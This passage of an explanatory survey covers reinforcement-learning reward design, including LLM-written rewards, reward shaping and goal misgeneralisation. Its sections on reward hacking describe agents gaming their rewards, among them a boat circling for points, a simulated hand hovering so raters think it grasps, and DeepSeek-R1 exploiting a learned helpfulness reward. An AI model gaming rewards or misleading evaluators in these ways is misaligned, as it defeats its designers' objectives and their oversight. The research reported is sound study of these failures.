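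Later methods dropped the planner. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces this line of work to Zheng, Oh and Singh, who in 2018 trained a policy together with an *intrinsic reward*, an extra reward produced by a learned function. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the sum of the task and intrinsic rewards, and adjusts the intrinsic reward's parameters so that the updated policy earns more task reward.

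### Rewards written by language models

A reward can also be a short computer program, which language models are good at writing. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) started from the optimal reward problem and used GPT-4 to propose candidate rewards. GPT-4 received a description of a simulated robot task and the simulator's source code, without the existing reward, and wrote 16 reward functions. The system trained a policy with each and measured its fitness. GPT-4 then received the best function, along with a summary of how each part of the reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each per task, so a single task could take 400 training runs. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) identifies this amount of training as the main drawback of the approach, since thousands of policy updates follow each request to the language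 model.

Ma and colleagues compared the result with two alternatives. One was the reward that the researchers who built the task had written by hand. The other was the fitness function itself, used directly as the training reward. For 20 tasks with two robot hands, this was a sparse reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. On the other nine tasks, they reported results on the scale

(Eureka − fitness alone) / |human − fitness alone|

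If training on fitness alone scored 2, the human-written reward 6 and Eureka 8, the result would be 1.5. A result of zero means no improvement over training on fitness alone.

Eureka matched or beat the human-written reward on all nine of these tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, or 24 of 29 in total (83%). On the nine tasks, it therefore also beat direct training on the fitness function wherever the human-written reward did. Its average improvement over the human-written rewards was 52%. Eureka had the advantage of choosing its rewards using the same measure that decided the final result, but the training settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards.

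Most of Eureka's rewards bore little resemblance to the human-written ones, especially on harder tasks. A few were negatively correlated with them and still worked much better. The optimal reward problem gives a reason to expect this, since a candidate reward succeeds by training a good policy and does not need to describe the task sensibly. When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores, without the summaries of training, average performance on the nine tasks fell by 28.6%, probably because a single score doesn't show which part of a reward is at fault.

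Researchers have since tried many changes to this procedure. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the candidates in a search tree so that the system can return to an earlier idea. *RDA* (2026) uses images of the robot's behaviour, whereas Eureka uses only numerical statistics. Most of these changes may not help much. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods, giving each the same amount of policy training. One that keeps a population of rewards did best overall, and the others hardly differed. Only four of 30 individual design choices clearly helped, and these were simple, such as keeping the best version of a policy from the whole training run instead of the last. Extra rounds also brought smaller and smaller improvements, probably because the language models mostly adjusted the weights of rewards they had already written.

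### The objective in the outer search

All of these methods still need the designer's score. The outer search uses it to choose between rewards, although the policy no longer trains on it directly. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) makes this criticism of Eureka, which can refine a reward but cannot define good performance. If the score leaves something out, the search will favour rewards that train policies to exploit the omission.

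Ma and colleagues found a mild case of this. Eureka's best reward for a simulated humanoid produced a fast runner. They then ran a version in which a person watched the results and described in words what should change, which produced a slower runner with a more stable gait. A large majority of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred the slower one.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports worse cases. Of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid walk or crawl, nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and both people who rated the videos judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both among the paper's authors, but the reward's flaw is clear without their ratings, because two simple hand-written programs earned comparable scores. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. In another task, a policy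 scored well for scratching a simulated patient's itch while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

*RDA* uses a model that understands images, rather than the benchmark score, to judge whether the robot completed the task. This works only if the images show what determines success. When people rated task completion in videos of simple manipulation tasks, such as pressing a button, their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score. The correlation was only 0.36 for the tasks with patients, where success depends partly on contact force, which is hard to see in a video.

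## When high reward does not mean the wanted behaviour

A learner can maximise its reward and still behave in a way nobody wanted. The reward may be a poor measure of success. It may measure success well but leave out how the learner should achieve it. Or the reward may be right, but the learner may have learned a different goal that earned the same reward during training.

### A boat that circles for points

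In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on these points, which found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

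OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. That is reasonable for people, nearly all of whom try to finish, but it failed for a learner rewarded only for points.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) draws on a collection of around 60 examples of this kind. In one, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, people judged whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it seemed to be holding the object.

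Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better learning algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. With the task reward, the bird that could see its worm did better the further ahead it planned, but planning further ahead would probably only help a boat circle more efficiently.

### How rarely a stand-in reward is safe

Researchers call this *reward hacking*: earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Suppose one reward captures everything the designer wants, and another, the *proxy*, stands in for it. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the first reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

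J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π′ to π would raise the proxy and make the behaviour worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is safe, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because it never ranks one clean room above two. Small changes in the owner's values can change whether a proxy is safe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

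These results assume that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Most learned policies are probabilistic, and then even the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom can favour a worse policy. Suppose one policy cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else. It gets an average proxy reward of 0.6 a day and is worth 0.6 a day to the owner. Another policy cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. Its average proxy reward is lower, at 0.5 a day, but it is worth 1.5 a day to the owner.

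Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with a finite number of states and actions. When all policies that choose actions with some probability are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the designer's reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking the action in that state times how often the policy does so, with later visits discounted. Each reward defines a direction in the space of these frequencies along which the return rises steadily. If two rewards define different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. With a finite list of policies, there may be no policy at the end of that step, which is why the cleaning robot could have a safe proxy. Considering only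 policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't rule out hacking, since small steps are still possible among them.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because its definition of hackability counts every misranked pair of policies, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a reward for washing dishes, which is hackable partly because some policy would solve climate change and neglect the dishes, though a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to find it. They consider their definition arguably too strict, and say that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They also cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to hacking in five.

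DeepSeek encountered reward hacking while training its language model DeepSeek-R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a second network to score how helpful an answer was and used its scores as a reward. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model's results on programming-contest problems fell. The developers therefore used learned rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. For mathematics and programming, they checked answers with fixed rules, because they had found that models come to exploit learned rewards during large-scale training.

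### Right answers in two languages

A rule that checks answers avoids this problem, but it leaves other parts of the response unconstrained. DeepSeek first used such rules to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model pretrained on text. The developers skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions because they suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. They trained the model with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each question. An answer earned one reward for being correct and another for putting the reasoning and the final answer between the right markers. Neither reward depended on how the reasoning itself was written.

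The training rewarded correct answers, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. If eight of the 16 answers to a question are right and all follow the format, each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1, whether it is in clear English or switches to Chinese halfway through. Similarly, a reward for speed does not specify a robot dog's gait, and a reward for winning at the board game Diplomacy does not specify which human conventions a player should follow.

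In a smaller experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model, language mixing got steadily worse during training, even though the reward did not depend on which language the model used. Switching languages may sometimes have helped the model reach the right answer, or the updates may have strengthened whatever habits the successful answers happened to contain.

For DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues added a language-consistency reward:

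language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

They added this directly to the other rewards. Leaving aside the format reward, a right answer with 90% of its words in the target language earns 1.9, and a wrong answer entirely in the target language earns 1. The language term can have a large effect even when the differences in language are small. Suppose all 16 answers are right, half of them score 0.9 for language and the other half score 1. Without the language term, every advantage would be zero. With it, the average reward is 1.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as those between right and wrong answers in an evenly split group.

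In the seven-billion-parameter experiment, the language reward kept the model's language stable. Its mathematics results stayed about the same, and its programming results fell slightly. Guo and colleagues accepted the decline because people prefer reasoning that they can read. The model was slightly worse by the task reward alone, but closer to the designer's objective. The remedy was also fairly narrow, since DeepSeek-R1 may still reason in English when asked a question in a language other than English or Chinese.

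DeepSeek also gave the model demonstrations, but most of the reasoning in them came from R1-Zero. The developers sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each of several thousand problems and kept those that were correct and readable. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, using their versions as examples, and translated mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question. People checked the results. The demonstrations therefore changed how the reasoning was written more than its content.

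The developers first trained DeepSeek-V3 Base to imitate these demonstrations, which produced Dev1, the first version of R1. Reinforcement learning with the language reward then produced Dev2. For the final model, they used about 800,000 further examples, many of them filtered answers from the earlier reinforcement learning, and then ran another round of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Last stage of training | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | AIME 2024 | Chinese school olympiad 2024 |
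|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Answer and format rewards | 46.6 | 77.9 | 88.1 |
| R1 Dev1 | Several thousand demonstrations | 71.7 | 59.0 | 58.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Answer and language rewards | 72.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 |
| R1 | Further examples, then mixed rewards | 83.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |

Guo and colleagues describe Dev1's reasoning as partly degraded compared with R1-Zero's, and they attribute this to the small number of demonstrations. But Dev1 was the base model trained only on demonstrations, not R1-Zero with demonstrations added. It scored 59.0% on AIME, where R1-Zero had started its training at 15.6%. A few thousand examples gave the model much of R1-Zero's skill at AIME problems and made it far better at following instructions. Reinforcement learning then closed most of the remaining gap on AIME.

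The final model still scored 9.3 points below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and 4.3 points below it on a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). Either the demonstrations or the added rewards could be responsible, since the two models differed in both.

### A coin at the end of every level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

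The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, so a policy that aimed for the coin and one that aimed for the right-hand end would have collected the same rewards. Which of the two the agent learned therefore depended on which was easier to learn with that network and training algorithm.

This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a learner keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps of experience. With the coin moved, the trained agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that runs through a level often hits the coin by accident, and the 3.63-point difference may reflect the trained agent's skill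 at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable to see what the agent had learned. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so its policy was to move right, not to go to the wall. The estimates from the agent's critic, the network that predicts returns, were highest just before the wall and hardly changed when the researchers removed the coin from the picture. The policy and critic networks were trained together on the same rewards but learned different substitutes for the coin.

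In another experiment, the agent was trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not determine whether colour or shape mattered, so it is hard to call this a mistake without knowing what the designer intended.

The substitute goal does not have to match the intended one perfectly. In a third game, the agent needed a key to open each chest, and only chests earned a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that such a substitute is easier to learn partly because the agent encounters it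 more often than the real reward. They connect this with the finding that limited agents often do better with a proxy reward, as the worm-hunting bird did. Being easier to learn makes a proxy helpful in training, but it can also leave the agent with a bad goal afterwards.

### Following the wrong guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a failure that researchers at DeepMind found by accident, whereas Langosco and colleagues designed their experiments to produce one. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route after it disappeared.

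The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong route. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere and was penalised repeatedly, scoring far below the 0 or 1 that random actions would usually have earned. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had the information to detect the problem, but it had never encountered an unreliable guide in training.

A less capable agent would have done less damage. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. Shah and colleagues call this a capability failure. They reserve the term "goal misgeneralisation" for a system that could carry out the intended task in the new situation but competently does something else. Their definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally.

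Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation can also differ in their effect on the measured reward. The boat kept earning a high score as it circled, whereas the sphere agent's score fell below zero, so a developer still measuring the reward would have known that something had failed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both problems can occur in one system, when a learner trained on a flawed reward also generalises badly from it.

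More varied training often helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But a little contrary evidence is not always enough. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected it from the monsters but earned no reward. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. The training data did distinguish the two goals, since only apples were rewarded, but preferring shields had worked well enough. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

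It is hard to say how common the problem is outside such experiments. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show it, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

### Behaviour that no step-by-step reward can single out

In all of these cases, the designer could have written a reward that favoured the intended behaviour. Abel and colleagues found exceptions to the reward hypothesis, and for some of them the designer could not have written such a reward. In one, an agent with two states and two actions should take a different action in each state.

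Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms, and its owner wants it to dim the lights in exactly one of them, no matter which. There are four fixed policies: dim in both rooms, in neither, in the first only or in the second only. The return of each policy is the sum of what the robot earns in the first room and what it earns in the second. Therefore

return(first only) + return(second only) = return(both) + return(neither)

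because each side adds up the same four amounts, for dimming and not dimming in each room. If the two acceptable policies both earned more than the two unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No reward for single steps can therefore put both acceptable policies on top, even if one of them is allowed to earn more than the other.

Another of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it chooses. Such tasks are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no such reward could express. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

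A reward that depends on past actions can solve the problem of the lights. It could be 1 whenever the robot's action differs from its previous one, which happens at every step if the robot dims in exactly one room and never otherwise. But rewards that depend on longer histories are harder to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

### Would a complete objective have been enough?

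One could argue that these are all the same mistake, because in each case the reward left out something its designer wanted. On this view, the boat's designers should have rewarded finishing the race, DeepSeek should have rewarded keeping to one language, and the owner of the two rooms needed a reward that depended on past events.

This is convincing for the boat and mostly right for R1-Zero, where one extra reward term stopped most of the language mixing and only slightly reduced performance. But the developers could add the term only after they had seen the problem, and they were lucky that it was easy to measure. A program can count the words in one language, but scoring how easy an argument is to follow is much harder. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues also suggests that leaving even minor wishes out of the reward always makes some hacking possible, although training may not find it.

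A more complete reward would have made little difference in the coin example. Suppose the designer had added a penalty of 5 for reaching the end of a level without the coin. In training, the coin was always at the end and touching it finished the level, so an agent would hardly ever incur the penalty. The returns and the updates would be almost unchanged. Adding terms to a reward makes no difference if the learner never meets the situations they cover.

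Defenders of the reply can say that the training levels are part of the objective too. Krakovna and colleagues define a task specification broadly enough to include the training environment, and in that sense the CoinRun designers did specify the task badly. This definition is useful because it directs attention to what the learner experiences as well as to the formula. But it also makes it much harder to "write down the full objective", because the designer has to foresee every feature that was constant in training and might change later. Few designers in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data, for example, and Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before COVID-19 and keeps booking restaurants during the pandemic.

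Even a designer who uses only rewards may need to know where the system will operate. Abel and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, each of several environments has a reward that expresses the task, but no single reward expresses it in all of them.

Demonstrations can convey some of the wanted behaviour that nobody has written down. OpenAI suggested using them to correct the boat agent, because nearly all people would try to finish the course and a learner that imitated them would do the same. DeepSeek's edited solutions likewise showed the model what readable reasoning looks like, without a formula for readability. But demonstrations can be ambiguous in the same way as rewards. Recordings of people playing CoinRun with the coin at the end of every level would fit "go right" as well as "get the coin", and the sphere agent failed because it had learned to copy its guide.

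## Adding hand-made guidance to the reward

When a learner never finds the goal, an engineer can add small rewards for getting closer to it. This is called *reward shaping*, and a badly chosen shaping reward can teach the learner to avoid the goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

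### Why circling paid

Suppose the goal is five steps away and reaching it earns 10. Each step towards it earns 1, and γ is 0.99. Riding straight to the goal returns

(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) + 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9 + 9.6 = 14.5

Stepping towards the goal and back again for ever earns 1 on every other step, which returns

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

The loop is worth more than three times as much as the goal. Raising the reward for the goal to 50 would make the goal worth more than the loop, unless γ is much closer to 1. With γ = 0.999, the learner looks about ten times as far ahead, and the loop returns 500.

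The engineer could instead subtract 1 from the reward for each step away from the goal. The loop is then worth only about 0.5, so riding to the goal is again the better choice. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found the general form of this fix in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

### Progress that has to be given back

In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives every state a score φ(s), its *potential*. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the discounted change in potential:

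F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

For the bicycle, φ can be minus the distance to the goal, which makes it zero at the goal. Moving from distance 5 to distance 4 then adds 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04 to the reward, and moving back adds 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95.

Over a path of N steps, the added rewards sum to

γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀) + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺφ(s_N) − φ(s₀)

The potential of each state along the way is added when the bicycle arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the terms for the two ends of the path remain. The start contributes 5. The end contributes nothing, either because the bicycle has reached the goal, where φ is zero, or because it rides forever and γᴺ shrinks to zero. The added rewards total 5 on every path, so the endless loop returns 5 and the direct route returns 5 + 9.6 = 14.6.

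A single trip back and forth still earns about 0.1 (1.04 − 0.99 × 0.95). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common claim that loops earn no shaping reward at all. Looping has no advantage because other behaviour earns just as much. For example, standing still at distance 5 for two steps also earns about 0.1.

Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping leaves the set of best policies unchanged. In Klassen's version of the proof, shaping subtracts φ(s) from the best achievable return after action a in state s. Because φ(s) does not depend on a, the actions in a state keep their order. At distance 5, without shaping, a step towards the goal is worth 9.61 and a step away is worth 9.41, if the best riding follows. Shaping raises both values by 5, to 14.61 and 14.41. The same shift applies to the returns of every policy,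 so policies that were nearly the best remain so.

They also proved that an added reward of any other form makes a wrong policy best in some environment, though multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also safe. Other forms can still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, a reward of 1 for each right action on the 20-step lock is not potential-based if the learner keeps it, but it does no damage because each attempt ends after 20 steps and the learner cannot loop to collect more. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) notes that most successful robot learning has relied on direct shaping rewards without the guarantee.

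### Where the guarantee stops

The proof assumes that γ is below 1 and potentials are bounded, or that every episode eventually ends. The final term, γᴺφ(s_N), also needs care because it depends on where the learner finishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The good exit has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the bad exit has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.99 and a starting potential of zero, the good exit yields 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 109.9 and the bad one yields 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so the learner prefers the bad exit.

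Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. The last step then cancels whatever the learner gained or lost from the guidance along the way. A state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

The designer may also revise the potential during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the best policies remain the best if each step uses the potential of the first state when the learner leaves it and the potential of the next state when the learner arrives. Bahrpeyma points out that many algorithms store old steps and learn from them again later. If such an algorithm updates the potential of the arrival state but keeps the old potential of the departure state, the terms no longer cancel and the proof no longer applies.

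### A head start for some learners

It is not obvious how shaping can help if it adds the same total to every path. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), a note that first appeared in 2003, explains how it does so in Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table of *Q-values*, one estimated return for each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the new state.

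Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but has φ(s) added to its initial Q-values. Suppose the shaped bicycle starts with every Q-value at zero and takes a step from distance 5 to distance 4. The gap between its old estimate and the new target is 1.04, all of it from the shaping reward. The unshaped bicycle starts with −5 at distance 5 and −4 at distance 4, so its gap is also 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04. Wiewiora proved by induction that the two learners make identical updates if they have the same experiences. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, as in most common methods.

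A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is. The ideal guess is the return that the best policy would earn from that state. With that potential, each right step of the bicycle has a total reward of zero, and a step away from the goal at distance 5 has a total reward of −0.19. The learner therefore gets feedback on whether a step was right immediately, rather than only after reaching the goal.

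A poor guess can slow learning down, even though the best policy stays the same. Suppose a wall blocks the bicycle two steps short of the goal, so that it has to turn back and go round. Each time the bicycle bumps into the wall and stays where it is, it earns 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = 0.02. A learner that always picks the action with the highest estimate will keep bumping into the wall for ever. Adding 10 to every potential except the goal's changes this reward to 0.99 × 8 − 8 = −0.08, so bumping soon looks worse than actions the learner has not tried. Wiewiora cites a more general result that starting values that are too low can make the search for a goal take exponentially long, whereas in environments without randomness, high ones keep the search time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

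The benefit also depends on the algorithm. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that potential-based shaping does not change the expected update in a policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE and can make individual updates noisier.

The lock shows why. Suppose an engineer who knows the combination sets φ to the number of right actions so far, and to zero after a mistake or at the end. With no discounting, a learner that has made five right actions will collect −5 in shaping from that point on, whether its next action is right or wrong. If the action is right, the learner earns 1 but gives it back later. Shaping therefore adds no information about which action was better to the return that REINFORCE uses, and REINFORCE still learns nothing from an attempt with 19 right actions. Q-learning does benefit, because it learns from each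 step's reward before the learner gives it back. GRPO, which gives each whole answer a single mark, would gain nothing either, because shaping would add the same amount to the mark of every answer to a problem and GRPO subtracts the group's average.

### Potentials learned from demonstrations

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good potential, but someone can show the robot what to do. A demonstration passes through the states that lead to success in order, so later states can receive higher potentials. The demonstrations guide the search, while the task reward still determines which policy is best.

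In *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration Through Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) compared shaping from demonstrations with HAT, another method of learning from demonstrations that was recent at the time. Shaping needed significantly fewer demonstrations, learned much faster and worked better when the demonstrations were not very good. In *Learning from demonstration for shaping through inverse reinforcement learning*, Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016) inferred a reward from the demonstrations and then used it for shaping. They report faster learning and better final performance than earlier methods in a maze and in a Mario game with 27 state variables.

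In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a real robot arm, learning the potential from five demonstrations per task. Their software tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target, and a language model writes short programs that turn these movements into a measure of progress. A numerical search tunes the constants in each program. A program scores well if its potential rises steadily during the demonstrations, if it identifies the stages of the task correctly and if the shaping reward is rarely negative. The language model then revises the best programs. Unlike Eureka, the search for programs uses only the recorded demonstrations and needs no training runs.

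The robot then trained with reinforcement learning, again using some demonstrations to initialise its policy. The table shows the number of successes in 20 attempts after different amounts of training.

| Task | Training reward | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box | Task reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a box | With learned potential | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Insert a peg | Task reward only | 0 | 0 | 8 |
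| Insert a peg | With learned potential | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb | Task reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unscrew a bulb | With learned potential | 0 | 3 | 9 |

A competing learned reward, also trained on a large collection of robot recordings, took 40 minutes to reach 20 successes out of 20 on the box and the peg, and never succeeded with the bulb. With the potential, the robot also learned to open two boxes of a different size and colour in 30 minutes, with 18 and 17 successes, whereas the task reward alone produced none.

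Demonstrations of success contain little information about failure, so a neural network can fit five of them closely without learning what a dropped object looks like. When Xu and colleagues replaced the short program with such a network, the potential followed the progress of successful attempts slightly better (its correlation with time rose from 0.97 to 0.99). But on a mixture of successful, partly successful and random attempts, its correlation with the benchmark's own ranking fell from 0.80 to 0.60.

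Xu and colleagues also noticed that a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment earns almost the same return as one that never touches it. To fix this, they added a second potential, which records the highest level of progress so far and does not fall when the robot drops the object. But this addition is also potential-based, so its total depends only on the potential at the start and end of the episode. It can separate the two failed attempts by their total return only if the potential is not zero at the end, which is the situation Grześ warned about. This is probably harmless here, since a successful attempt also passes every level.

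### How much a wrong potential costs

The guarantee should matter most when the guidance is unreliable. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tested this with guidance from a vision language model instead of demonstrations. They showed the model pairs of pictures of a simulated robot, asked which was closer to the goal, and trained a network on the answers to score pictures. They added this score directly to the task reward in one set of runs and used it as a potential between 0 and 0.9 in another. Reaching the goal earned 1, so the reward for the final step was still positive after the robot's potential was subtracted.

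The model's answers were often wrong. Its accuracy on the seven tasks ranged from 48% to 75%, while always choosing the same side would score 49.5%. In the five tasks where the model beat that baseline, the potential sped up learning compared with the task reward alone. Adding the score directly helped about as much in two of these tasks but led to poor policies in the other three. In the remaining two tasks, where the answers were no better than chance, the potential still helped slightly.

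Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with artificial labels of known accuracy on a door-opening task, with 20 runs at each accuracy level. Mostly wrong labels tended to slow learning at first. But even when every label was wrong, the robot eventually learned the task and did better than with no shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the wrong potential may have made the robot explore more. If so, part of the gain from a good potential may come from extra exploration rather than from the information it carries about the task.

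### What shaping cannot decide

Potential-based shaping is safe because it provably preserves how the task reward ranks behaviours, but this also limits what it can do. Suppose a robot dog earns the same return for shuffling on its knees as for trotting, because both match the commanded speed. An engineer builds a potential from recordings of a real dog, so that dog-like postures score highly. From a given starting position, shaping still adds the same total to both gaits, so they remain tied. Likewise, a correct answer in two languages would still score as well as one in clear English. The boat that circles for points would keep circling, because circling would still earn more than racing.

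Shaping can still affect which gait the robot ends up with, because it changes what the robot tries first. If trotting and shuffling are equally good, the reward doesn't push a robot that learns to trot early towards shuffling, or back to trotting if later training happens to move it away. To make the trot strictly better, the added reward has to change the ranking of policies, as rewards from a discriminator do.

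### Hints that work backwards

Gupta and colleagues tested potential-based shaping in two standard control problems. The designer's hints were extra rewards for particular behaviour. In CartPole, the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, and the best possible score is 500. The hints favoured the actions of either a good policy or a very bad one. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and the best score is about 1. The hints favoured either the actions of a good policy or high speed, which is only partly useful.

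| Use of the hints | CartPole, good hints | CartPole, bad hints | MountainCar, good hints | MountainCar, speed hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added directly | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based formula | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-level method | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Potential-based shaping seems to have turned good hints into bad ones and bad hints into good ones. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to hints that depended on the action as well as the state, which voids the guarantee. If h(s, a) is the hint for an action, the added rewards from that action onwards telescope to −h(s, a), plus a term for the end of the episode. An action with a hint of 1 therefore loses 1 from its return, which discourages the learner from taking the actions that the designer recommended. These results are a good reason not to put action hints into the formula, but they do not contradict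 the theorem, which covers only potentials that depend on the state alone. Bahrpeyma notes that advice about actions is safe only if it enters the choice of action rather than the reward.

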